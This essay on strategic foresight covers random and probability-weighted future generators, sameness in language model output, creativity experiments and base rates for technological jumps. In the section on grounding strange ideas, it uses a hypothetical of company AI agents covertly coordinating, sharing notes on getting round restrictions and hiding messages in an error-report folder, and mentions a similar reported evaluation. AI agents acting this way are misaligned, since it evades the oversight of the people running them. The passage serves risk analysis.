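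Psychologists have tested random stimuli in general, but this deck would be easy to test directly. Watson once remarked that even reading names out of the phone book is mildly generative, so random names would make a good comparison. One set of groups could use the deck, a second could use random names, and a third could spend the same time answering a plain question about what might change. Judges who didn't know which groups produced which ideas could count how many ideas from each set exposed an assumption worth checking.

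## Probability-weighted generators and language models as sources of futures

Candy and Watson's deck generates futures without regard to how likely they are. A computer program can instead include each development with the probability the user assigns to it. Kokotajlo (2020) published such a program, written with Asya Bergal, in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* on the website of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

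The page lists more than forty developments that might happen before advanced AI arrives and would matter for AI safety or policy. They include much cheaper computing, stronger tools for persuading people, a global catastrophe and new social movements about AI. Kokotajlo gathered them by brainstorming, asking other people and reading sources such as Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies. The user enters a credence in a box beside each development, and the "Generate Future" button produces one random future as a list of the developments that happen in it. Users can also load Kokotajlo's own credences, which took him a few seconds each.

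Kokotajlo had two reasons for leaving the choice to a program. People who imagine a detailed future usually start with a feature that interests them, such as an AI takeover, and add whatever seems to fit, so they invent a past to justify the ending, whereas real events run forwards. People are also probably bad at picking futures at random in proportion to how likely they think each one is. If ten independent developments each have a 10 per cent chance, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them happens, but few storytellers would leave all ten out of a third of their futures.

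### Futures that look too crazy

For each development, the program in effect draws a random number between 0 and 1 and includes the development if the number is below the user's credence in it. Kokotajlo once decided that the credences were probably all too high, because the futures they generated were "too crazy".

Adding up the credences is a useful check, because someone who fills in forty boxes one at a time is unlikely to do it. Forty credences of 0.25 look modest, but they imply an average of ten major developments per future, whether or not the developments depend on each other. Dependence does affect the spread around that average. With independent draws, fewer than five of the forty happen in only 1.6 per cent of futures. If the developments tended to come together, both quiet and very eventful futures would be more common.

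The check also relies on the user's sense of what is crazy, which strange exercises are supposed to challenge. A user in 1900 who drew the upheavals that came by 1933 would probably have lowered the credences too. Lowering them is safer when there is a separate reason to expect fewer upheavals, such as a count of upheavals in earlier periods.

### Developments that depend on each other

Kokotajlo's page warns that the button ignores correlations. Suppose that B can happen only after A, and that the user gives each a credence of 0.3. Independent draws produce these futures:

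| Future | Calculation | Share of futures |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 × 0.3 | 9% |
| A without B | 0.3 × 0.7 | 21% |
| B without A (impossible) | 0.7 × 0.3 | 21% |
| Neither | 0.7 × 0.7 | 49% |

More than a fifth of the futures are impossible. If the list contains ten separate pairs like this, only about 9 per cent of futures contain no such error.

Kokotajlo suggests redoing any future that seems silly, but this changes the odds. Suppose B can't happen without A, and a user gives each a 30 per cent chance. If the two are drawn independently and the user throws out every future with B but not A, A happens in 38 per cent of the remaining futures and B in 11 per cent. If both really have a 30 per cent chance, B must happen whenever A does. A user who didn't mean that has either given B too high a probability or meant 30 per cent as the chance of B once A has happened.

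Kokotajlo instead suggests working in five-year steps. The user enters the chance of each development in the next five years, generates a future, revises the chances in light of what happened in that future, and repeats. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that AI can take over many office jobs only after computing becomes much cheaper.

| Development | Credence, years 1–5 | Random number | Credence, years 6–10 | Random number |
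|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much cheaper computing | 0.30 | 0.12: happens | Already happened | |
| AI takes over many office jobs | 0 | 0.55: doesn't happen | 0.40 | 0.27: happens |
| A mass movement to restrict AI | 0.10 | 0.64: doesn't happen | 0.10 | 0.81: doesn't happen |

Cheaper computing arrives in the first step, so the user raises the credence that AI takes over office jobs from 0 to 0.40. It would have stayed at 0 if computing had not become cheaper. Many people then lose their jobs, so the user might raise the credence for a mass movement to 0.50 for years 11 to 15. Over many runs, AI takes over office jobs within ten years in 12 per cent of futures (0.3 × 0.4), and never without cheaper computing.

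Some error remains within each step. A credence of 0 for the job losses in the first step rules out a future in which computing becomes cheap in year 1 and the jobs disappear in year 4. If the user enters 0.1 to allow for this, 7 per cent of first steps contain the job losses without the cheap computing. One-year steps would reduce the error, but forty developments over twenty years would then need up to 800 credences instead of 160. A programmer could instead have the button draw one development first, and draw a second only if the first has happened. That works for a few known links, but describing every possible dependence among forty developments would take more than a trillion numbers.

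Kokotajlo used the five-year method to write one detailed future, drawing a random number for each year to determine whether AGI arrived. He thought this was less biased than the usual way of imagining a future. That is plausible, but anyone using the method still chooses new probabilities after seeing the story so far, and could assign a higher one to a dramatic continuation.

An older method removes that temptation by fixing the links beforehand. *Cross-Impact Gaming Applied to Global Resources* (Helmer, 1978) divided the fifty years to 2027 into ten five-year "scenes". The model contained nine possible events, including a fusion power plant and control of the weather, and eleven trends, such as population and food per person. In each scene, a computer drew which events happened, then used a table of their effects on each other to adjust the chances for the next scene. Filling in the table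 is laborious, because twenty items have 380 possible links. Few scenario planners took up such methods. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014), early planners who avoided probabilities, such as Shell's, had largely convinced their successors to do the same.

Rules can also exclude impossible futures without using probabilities. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program in which each event has conditions that must hold before it can happen. The program finds every distinct outcome it can reach in five events. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, it put five of the fifteen pairs of countries at war. Those five included all three pairs that had gone to war by January 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only 2 per cent of the time, but the researchers knew about the wars when they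 published the test, and some pairs are obvious candidates for war.

### What weighting cannot supply

A weighted draw rarely shows users developments they consider unlikely. Suppose one of forty developments has a credence of 0.01. A user who presses the button twenty times has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the program instead picked three of the forty at random each time, ignoring the credences, the chance would be 79 per cent.

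The weighted version suits someone who wants to know what their beliefs imply, while the unweighted version suits someone who wants to spend time on what they normally dismiss. But unweighted futures do not reflect likelihood. A development that the user considers 90 per cent certain would appear in only 7.5 per cent of them.

Weighting also cannot correct a probability estimate that is too low. If someone assigns 0.02 to a development that deserved 0.5, it will appear in only about 2 of every 100 futures, and generating more futures will not fix the error. An event that nobody listed will never appear with either kind of draw.

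### Language models and the same few ideas

A language model doesn't need a list of developments from the user, so it might supply some that the user left out. Whether it does depends partly on the user. *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI* (Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri, 2025) found that innovation managers used ChatGPT in three ways: to do the whole job, to find information that supported their own thinking, and to confirm what they already believed.

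The bigger worry is that language models keep producing the same ideas. A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, according to probabilities learned from existing text. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that this pulls its output towards what is typical. Prediction can't fully explain the sameness, because a program that sampled faithfully from those probabilities would reproduce the variety of the original text. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) mentions as another possible cause.

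In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each from every model, and scored the similarity of each pair of answers, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

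The researchers used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2, as their baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request will share a subject and a format. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still scored above 0.8. For all pairs, the figure was about 61 per cent, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the effect is smaller under a fairer comparison but doesn't disappear. Fifteen newer models also compared time to a river in 80.5 per cent of their metaphors for it.

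People may use the river metaphor just as often, but neither study includes human responses for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but dropped them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories from an online forum where people write in response to prompts. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. A scenario is closer to a story than to a metaphor, so this result is more relevant to foresight.

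Sameness matters most when many organisations use similar models. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which is about predicting rather than inventing, describes a shift from varied human errors to systematic model errors. If ten ministries each have an independent 30 per cent chance of thinking of a certain wild card, the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. If they all rely on one model that has a 30 per cent chance of suggesting the card to all of them and otherwise suggests it to none, the chance is only 30 per cent.

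### A test on a foresight exercise

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to fill in futures wheels for four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to die with providers. Six copies of the model, each with a different attitude to AI, worked out three rounds of consequences. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each use. They also asked 42 experts and 42 laypeople to fill in wheels, some with AI help.

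The model produced 27 to 47 distinct risks per use, compared with 7 to 17 from experts working without AI and 23 to 32 from experts with AI help. Other experts, who didn't know where the risks came from, rated their novelty on a scale of 1 to 5. The model's risks averaged 2.6 to 3.0, while most of the human averages for novelty and originality were between 1 and 2.3. On average, raters still didn't agree that the model's risks were novel. Different people rated the two sets, so the gap is less certain. Raters also judged the human risks more likely and more severe.

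After about 20 runs, the model produced few new risks. The mix of risk types was also more than 95 per cent similar from run to run, but this is weaker evidence of repetition, since two runs can both produce mostly social risks and still contain different ideas. The published lists for all four products include extra strain on health services, which suggests that the model was partly drawing on general worries about technology. One reviewer dismissed data breaches because they can happen with any AI.

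Seven senior specialists reviewed the risks the model had identified for the toy, the griefbot and the app, and added 19 that it had missed. One was that a child might tell the toy about abuse and no adult would hear of it. Another was that children would grieve when a company discontinued a toy they loved. These risks are smaller than the collapse of trust in institutions, but a manufacturer can act on them now, for example by checking what the toy does when a child says that someone is hurting them.

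The test used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might have found some of the 19. It also measured opinions about the risks, not whether any of them came true.

### Getting more variety

The simplest way to vary a model's output is to raise its temperature setting, which makes unlikely words more likely. Suppose the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to about 59, 26 and 15 per cent. But a higher temperature affects every word choice, including those where only one word makes sense. If the chance of a nonsensical word at each step rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, the chance that a 500-word scenario contains at least one rises from 5 to 39 per cent.

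| Method | Effect on variety | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the temperature | Thennal D K and Hatzel found no meaningful improvement in stories | Jiang and colleagues warn that the text tends to become incoherent |
| Min-p sampling, which excludes words far less likely than the favourite, at a high temperature | Fewer almost identical answers | Most pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 |
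| Ask for startling imagery, or for something most models wouldn't say | The commonest idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 per cent | Answers with no classifiable idea rose from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 |
| Give copies of the model different attitudes | Fröhling and colleagues got a wider mix of risks and benefits | Optimists mostly added benefits and pessimists risks |

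The third row, from Schaeffer and colleagues' test of six wordings on 15 models, is less encouraging than it looks. About 41% of answers to the plain request contained a recognisable idea other than the most common one, compared with between 35% and 43% for the strongest rewordings. Those rewordings mostly replaced the most common idea with answers that nobody could classify, which may have been muddled or too unusual for the labels. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't measure quality.

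A group could also leave the random selection to a program like Kokotajlo's. It could ask several models and several people for possible developments, merge the lists, have the program draw a few, and have a model write the scenario. This would prevent the model from returning to the same subjects, but not from treating each one in its usual way. The group would still have to check the scenario because, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, scenarios written by language models read smoothly but often contain contradictions.

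A model can write far more scenarios than people can read, but another model may not judge their novelty as people do. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), researchers generated 8,356 scenarios about the risks of AI at work. A model rated them all, and workers rated 450. Both found the scenarios highly plausible, with average ratings of 4.81 out of 5 from the model and 4.03 from the workers. Their ratings differed most on novelty, which matters most in a search for wild cards.

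Detail may mislead a judge as well. When *Reasoning Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared 14 models on financial scenarios, scores for novelty and elaboration rose together, with a correlation of 0.80 for GPT-4o. Unusual ideas may simply need more explanation, but a judge may mistake a detailed scenario for an original one. Cutting every scenario to the same length before rating would help separate originality from detail.

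## What experiments on creativity show about instructions to be strange

Dator's law can't show whether people who try to be ridiculous will come up with useful ideas. Psychologists and design researchers have tested related claims in the laboratory, mostly with imaginary animals, short stories and product designs. These are very different from scenarios, but the experiments separate factors that a workshop combines, such as the instruction to be strange, the prompt and the starting point.

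### Animals from another planet

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward published studies in which people invented animals for a distant planet. Most of the animals had eyes, legs and matching left and right sides, even when Ward asked people to use their wildest imagination. Science fiction authors showed the same tendency. Ward called this tendency structured imagination. He thought people usually start with a familiar example that comes to mind easily, then alter it.

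Ward and Sifonis (1997), in *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, tested whether a stronger instruction would help. They divided 105 college students into three groups:

- The control group invented alien animals without special instructions.
- The second group had to make their creatures as wildly different from Earth animals as they could.
- The third group imagined things that might live on another planet. The researchers didn't ask for drawings at first, or limit the group to animals.

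The first two groups were equally likely to produce symmetrical creatures with the usual senses and limbs. The second group added more variations, but mainly by changing the number of sense organs and limbs, so a creature might have five eyes but still rely on sight.

The third group was more likely to leave out the usual senses and limbs, although 75 per cent of its members still included them, and its creatures were still symmetrical. Dropping the word "animal" therefore moved people further from the basic design than demanding wild differences did. A facilitator who asks for a wildly different bank may get one with robot cashiers, whereas asking how strangers might come to trust each other with money doesn't assume there is a bank. The Object cards in Candy and Watson's game have the same drawback as the word "animal".

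Ward's group later tested how differently worded instructions affected the imaginary fruit people came up with. Without special instructions, 66 per cent of participants said they had based their ideas on real fruit or something similar. Telling people to be as creative as possible hardly changed this figure (62 per cent), but telling them to use their wildest imagination and not feel bound by fruit on Earth reduced it to 48 per cent. Both instructions modestly raised the average originality rating, from about 2.6 to 3.1 or 3.2 on a seven-point scale.

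*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* criticises this kind of research because the task brings familiar examples to mind, and describes an experiment that used abstract shapes instead. The criticism is fair if the aim is to measure imagination in general, but foresight facilitators also name familiar things, so they should expect results similar to those of the criticised research.

Another finding was that people who learned that an alien was intelligent gave it more human features. A group that imagines advanced AI may likewise picture one very clever person and overlook that a company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. If asked to make the AI stranger, the group might only give that person an odder personality.

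### Stories from unrelated words

A random prompt changes the material people start with as well as their instructions. In *Enter the dragon*, Howard-Jones describes a 2005 experiment in which trainee drama teachers made up stories from sets of three words, some related and some not. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2011) reports that the participants also had to be creative in some stories and uncreative in others. In its examples, "brush", "teeth" and "shine" led to a story about children who brushed their teeth every night, while "cow", "zip" and "star" led to one about a cow that zipped up a space suit and flew over a star.

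Independent judges rated the stories from unrelated words as more creative. Howard-Jones wondered whether this was "a bit of a cheat", since any story with a cow, a zip and a star in it might seem creative. Scans of the participants' brains showed that activity associated with creativity in this task rose when the words were unrelated. Howard-Jones took this as strong evidence that the method makes people think more creatively.

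The scans suggest that people were thinking differently, but unrelated words are also harder to combine, and extra brain activity doesn't make a story better. The same doubt applies to random futures cards. If a player draws "zoo", "beverage" and "disgust", some of the scenario's strangeness comes from the deck, whatever the player writes.

In *Neural dynamics of semantic control underlying generative storytelling*, Rastelli, Greco and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing absurdity itself. They asked 24 people to make up stories from three words, with eight stories under each of three instructions. An ordinary story had to make sense without being new, a random story had to be new without making sense, and a creative story had to be new and make sense.

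The researchers then used language software to score the stories in two ways. Semantic distance measures how much the three given words differ in meaning from the other words in the story. Surprise measures how hard it is for the software to predict the given words when they are hidden, so a high score means the words don't fit the story well. The table shows the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

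| Comparison | Difference in semantic distance | Difference in surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Creative minus ordinary | 0.65 | 0.22 (could be chance) |
| Random minus creative | 0.20 (could be chance) | 0.87 |
| Random minus ordinary | 0.76 | 1.13 |

Asking people for creative stories increased the stories' semantic distance with little loss of fit. Asking for random stories made the fit much worse, as the instruction required, and added little or no extra distance. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it can't rule out a moderate gain in distance. Still, the result gives facilitators a reason to ask for new ideas that hold together rather than tell people that anything goes.

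### Distant sources of inspiration

Many writers on creativity believe that the best ideas come from distant fields. A favourite example is Velcro, which George de Mestral invented after noticing how burdock seeds cling. Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014), in *Do The Best Design Ideas (Really) Come From Conceptually Distant Sources*, looked for evidence of this on OpenIDEO, a website where people propose solutions to social and environmental problems and cite the sources that inspired them. For the problem of discarded electronics, a near source might be an existing recycling scheme, while a distant one might be a description of how people become attached to their possessions.

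The study covered 707 proposals by 357 people across 12 problems. Software measured how much the subject matter of each source overlapped with that of the problem. Expert panels had shortlisted 16 per cent of the proposals, based on both novelty and potential impact.

Proposals based on nearer sources were more likely to be shortlisted. If a proposal had a 16 per cent chance of reaching the shortlist, moving its furthest source one standard deviation further away would reduce that chance to about 12 per cent, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 9 to 15 per cent. Proposals with very distant sources did about as well as those that cited none, and the pattern was similar for all 12 problems.

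This was not an experiment, because people chose their own sources. They may also have forgotten to cite some. Chan and colleagues didn't measure novelty separately, so distant sources may have made proposals more original but less practical. But contributors had weeks to work on their ideas, while many laboratory experiments allow an hour or less, and the extra time should have helped them use distant sources.

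The results of those experiments conflict. Chan and colleagues point out that most had 12 or fewer people in each group. Of the four with at least 18, two showed an advantage for distant sources and two didn't.

Fu, Chan and colleagues (2013) ran one of the larger experiments, reported in *The Meaning of "Near" and "Far"*. They asked 72 students to design a cheap, portable device that collects energy from human movement. After ten minutes, a third of the students read three patents similar to the problem, a third read three dissimilar ones, and the rest kept working without any. All then had another 15 minutes.

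Reading the distant patents made students' most novel ideas less novel. On average, each student's most novel idea scored 0.82 standard deviations lower on novelty than in the near-patent group, and 0.91 lower than among students who read nothing. The quality of their best ideas was also 0.76 lower than in the near-patent group. The students who read nothing had five extra minutes to think, which may have helped them, but the two groups of readers had equal time.

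In an earlier experiment with the same problem and almost the same procedure, the same researchers had found that distant patents improved novelty and quality. After comparing the patents from both experiments, they concluded that "near" and "far" are relative and that a source can be too far away to help. This explanation is reasonable, but they reached it after seeing the conflicting results. A proper test would set several distances in advance. The OpenIDEO results don't settle the matter, because the sources there probably didn't include any as remote as the distant patents.

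What the source has in common with the problem may matter more than how distant it is. Fu, Murphy and colleagues (2014) tested a method for finding patents on inventions with similar functions, and it significantly increased the novelty of designers' solutions. Burdock seeds are a distant source for a clothes fastener, but both have to hold on to cloth. A card drawn at random comes with no such connection, so the players have to find one.

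Distant comparisons don't necessarily lead to very different ideas either. In the conversations of a real design team, Chan and Schunn (2014) found that such comparisons tended to lead to concepts more similar to those the team had already discussed.

### Whether to start strange or familiar

People can make a strange idea more practical or a practical idea stranger. Berg (2014), in *The Primal Mark*, compared these approaches in experiments that varied how novel people's starting material was. Familiar starting points led to more useful but less novel ideas than new ones did. People's ideas tended to be both novel and useful when they started with something new and then added familiar elements.

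In an interview with Abrahams (2021), Berg illustrated this with a mammogram machine. Medical researchers visiting NASA learned of a method for picking out stars in noisy data from the Hubble Space Telescope. They realised it could also pick out abnormal tissue, and built it into a machine that worked much like the ones doctors already used. Berg thinks they probably would not have found the method by trying to improve an existing machine.

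The example supports starting with something new, but not with something absurd. The telescope method already worked on the same kind of problem, finding a faint object in a noisy image. A group given a telescope as a random prompt might have copied an irrelevant feature, such as its mountaintop location.

Berg's result offers some support for the order of work in the Manoa Mash-up, where groups build a distant future first and then connect it to the present. It also suggests that adding a wild card to a finished scenario may come too late to make the scenario very original, though it could still expose a weakness in a plan.

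Too much familiarity or too much novelty seems to be a problem. According to Columbia Business School, two of its professors, Toubia and Netzer, analyzed more than 4,000 ideas and found that creative ones had a good balance of the two.

### When a worse average is worth accepting

The experiments support using new starting points and instructions that free people from familiar examples. They provide little evidence that more strangeness is always better. More novel ideas are often less useful, and beyond some point, pushing for strangeness may make ideas less useful without making them any more novel.

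A defender of absurd exercises can accept this and still want to use them, because a foresight group needs a few excellent ideas rather than a good average, and can discard the rest. Suppose ordinary ideas average 50 points for usefulness with a standard deviation of 10, while strange ideas average 45 with a standard deviation of 20. If scores follow a bell curve, about 4 in 100 strange ideas score above 80, compared with about 1 in 700 ordinary ones.

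The argument depends on strange ideas varying more in quality than ordinary ones. If they averaged 45 and varied no more than ordinary ideas, only about 1 in 4,000 would score above 80. The evidence on this is mixed. In their earlier experiment, Fu and colleagues found that distant patents made quality more variable, and that the best ideas tended to be better when quality varied more. In the 2013 experiment, the best ideas from the distant-patent group were worse.

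The group must also be able to recognise the excellent ideas. If it can't, the ideas it picks will be closer to average quality, which is lower for the strange ideas.

### Why the results may not carry over to foresight

None of these experiments tested whether an idea described something that later happened. The patent experiments measured novelty as rarity, so a solution scored higher if fewer people had thought of it. Suppose that in 2019, 50 people each named a danger for the next decade, and 20 said a pandemic while one said a worldwide shortage of left shoes. If an answer's rarity is the share of people who gave a different answer, the pandemic scores 0.6 and the shoe shortage scores 0.98.

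Usefulness is also easier to judge in a design than in a scenario. An engineer can estimate from a sketch how much energy a hand crank will produce and whether someone could carry it. A judge cannot check a scenario for 2045 this way and may fall back on whether it seems plausible today. A scenario that rightly includes a real discontinuity could then lose marks for usefulness because it departs from the present.

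Berg's research on circus acts comes closer to a test of foresight because it compared predictions with the reactions of more than 13,000 audience members. As Berg told Abrahams, about 300 circus performers and managers each watched ten videos of acts and predicted how much audiences would like them. Performers overrated their own acts but judged other people's more accurately than managers did. Managers undervalued novel acts, some of which were among the most successful, while others flopped.

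In a follow-up experiment, Berg found that coming up with novel ideas helps people recognise other people's good ideas. This suggests that officials who spend an hour inventing strange futures might produce nothing worth keeping, but become better at judging the next strange report. However, the circus research was about what audiences enjoy, and being able to spot a popular act may not help an official tell which warning about AI is right.

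Laboratory experiments may also miss the social benefit of absurd exercises, which make it safer for people to raise taboo subjects. The students who designed energy devices worked alone and had no careers at stake. To test for this benefit, researchers would need to ask officials privately for their ideas before a meeting, then count how many of those ideas they mention with and without a rule that everyone must say something absurd.

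## How a strange idea is tied to causes and evidence

After inventing strange futures, a group has to decide which deserve more work. Hauptman and Steinmüller want foresight to use "methodologically controlled" imagination. In their view, ideas may be counter-intuitive but must be coherent, and nobody should water down a freakish idea just to make it easier to explain. They admit that it is hard to say where useful fantasy ends, and they offer requirements but no procedure.

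One workable procedure has four steps, which together amount to grounding:

1. Name the present assumption that the idea breaks.
2. Describe a path of causes from today to the imagined event.
3. List early observations that would make the event more likely.
4. Name a decision that would change if the event were likely enough.

### Two ideas taken through the steps

iKnow's catalogue includes an invisibility spray that ordinary shops sell at a price most people can afford. People treat it as fun at first, and then armies find uses for it. The other idea here is that AI agents in a company start to coordinate without permission. The company is invented, runs several hundred agents and is doing the exercise in early 2026.

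| Step | Agents that coordinate | Invisibility spray |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption it breaks | Each agent works alone, so checking them one at a time is enough | Guards and cameras can see an intruder |
| Path from today | Agents share a folder, one leaves a note about getting round a restriction, and others find it and use it | None that fits what physicists know about light |
| Early observation | Agents leave instructions for each other in places meant for something else | A laboratory hides a large object from every side in ordinary light |
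| Decision it changes | Whether agents may write to shared storage | None yet |

The spray fails at the second step. To hide a person, a coating would have to guide light from the wall behind around the body and send it on as if nobody were there, for every colour and every angle. In 2006 researchers at Duke University steered microwaves around a small copper cylinder, but only in a flat plane and a narrow band of frequencies. Their device was a set of rings wider than the cylinder rather than a thin coating. Light guided around an object also travels further than light that passes straight by, and materials can compensate for the delay only over a narrow range of colours.

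This gap is easy to miss in the catalogue entry because the entry starts with a finished spray and describes what follows from it. Hauptman and Steinmüller observe that science fiction writers usually ask "What if?" and only rarely "How could this happen?" A writer can answer "What if?" for any invention.

The spray breaks an assumption that is still worth checking, as Voros recommends on The Voroscope for any idea that people call impossible. In 2019 researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium showed that a common image-recognition program could fail to detect a person holding a printed pattern. A shop that relies on software to watch its cameras could run a similar test with a colour printer. It could also have thought of this test without the spray, by asking how thieves might beat the cameras.

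The agents idea passes all four steps. It is an easy example to choose now because agents in an OpenAI evaluation did something similar in July 2026, but the table does not rely on knowledge of that event.

An observation supports an idea only if it is more likely when the idea is true than when it is false. Suppose the company puts the chance of unauthorised coordination between its agents at 5 per cent. Its security team then finds messages between agents in a folder meant for error reports. The team thinks it would find such messages 40 per cent of the time if the agents were starting to coordinate, and 5 per cent of the time otherwise, because a bug could produce similar text. The chance of coordination rises to about 30 per cent (0.05 × 0.4, divided by 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.05). A rise in newspaper articles about rogue agents would leave it at 5 per cent if the articles were equally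 likely whether or not the agents were coordinating.

The observation matters if it moves the company's estimate of the probability past the point where a decision changes. If coordination would cost €1 million, giving each agent separate storage for €20,000 is worthwhile at any probability above 2 per cent, provided it works, so the company should do it straight away. Suspending all the agents for a month might cost €200,000, which is worthwhile only above 20 per cent. The messages in the error folder would justify the suspension as well.

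### Why a causal story is not evidence

The second step adds detail, which makes a story more convincing but less likely. In a 1983 article, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the resulting mistake the conjunction fallacy: judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test, 142 students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They then judged whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

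Another of their tests is closer to foresight. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

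The analysts rated the longer story more than three times as likely as the shorter one, though it covers only some of the ways in which relations could break down. Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. A ministry that reads only one scenario likewise has no other version to compare it with.

Some psychologists have objected that the students may have taken "probable" to mean something like "believable", or "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Wording does affect people's answers. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 per cent did.

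A foresight group can borrow that wording by asking in how many of 100 possible futures an event happens. For the company with the agents, the answers might look like this:

| Event within a year | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Agents coordinate without permission | 5 |
| They do so through a shared folder | 2 |
| They do so through a shared folder after an engineer switches off a check to meet a deadline | Fewer than 1 |

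Hauptman and Steinmüller also warn forecasters against being too specific, but detail gives people something to check. The story itself is only a list of places to look, and the evidence is what people find there. If a path has four steps at 30 per cent each, finding that the first two have already happened raises the overall chance from 0.8 to 9 per cent.

### How often trends have jumped

Another way to judge a claim about a sudden break is to look for a base rate. AI Impacts, the group that published Kokotajlo's generator, tried this for technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it arrived.

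Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the record is 95 years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and a jump of more than 100 years a large one. It called the jump robust if it judged the old trend clear enough for the new point to stand out.

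The researchers examined 38 trends, including the heights of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the ratings of chess programs. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, of which 39 were large. Only 14 of those were also robust, and these came from ten events. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump.

The nuclear bomb was the largest of the ten in military terms. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to about twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

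On average, a trend had one large robust jump about every thousand years. That suggests a chance of about 1 per cent that a given trend will have one in the next decade. This estimate could be too high or too low. AI Impacts picked trends that it thought likely to contain jumps, so an ordinary trend should have fewer. But nine of the ten events took place after 1857, which may reflect faster change or just better records.

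The count also shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903 but didn't have the range to cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the speed record for crossing the ocean jumped. Intercontinental missiles caused another jump in 1957. A missile that coasts most of the way has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to get across, so Grace thinks anyone following rocket progress could have predicted the jump.

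In the second grounding step, a planner can therefore look for an ability that is improving steadily but doesn't matter until it passes a threshold, which is a better target than a good story. For example, notes from other agents are of little use to an agent that can work unsupervised for ten minutes, but much more useful to one that can work for several days. A company can measure how long its agents work unsupervised.

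A jump on one measure may mean little on another. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. This was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was quicker for anything over about 1,400 words. Some famous advances in AI do not count as jumps because they never got ten years ahead of their trend. Examples are the best chess programs and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the boom in neural networks.

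### Did OpenAI's pretraining loss jump in 2026?

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that can be used for the same calculation. They concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before its developers train it to solve problems and follow instructions. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that loss is the key to understanding progress in AI.

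According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to the uncertainty of a choice between 2.7 equally likely continuations for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the later model.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted lines to the pretraining loss figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the speed-up at between four and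 ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

Nine months at the faster rate come to a fall of 0.117. AI Impacts' method turns this into years:

| Speed compared with the old rate | Progress in nine months, in years at the old rate | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 7.1 times | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 times | 7.5 | 6.8 |

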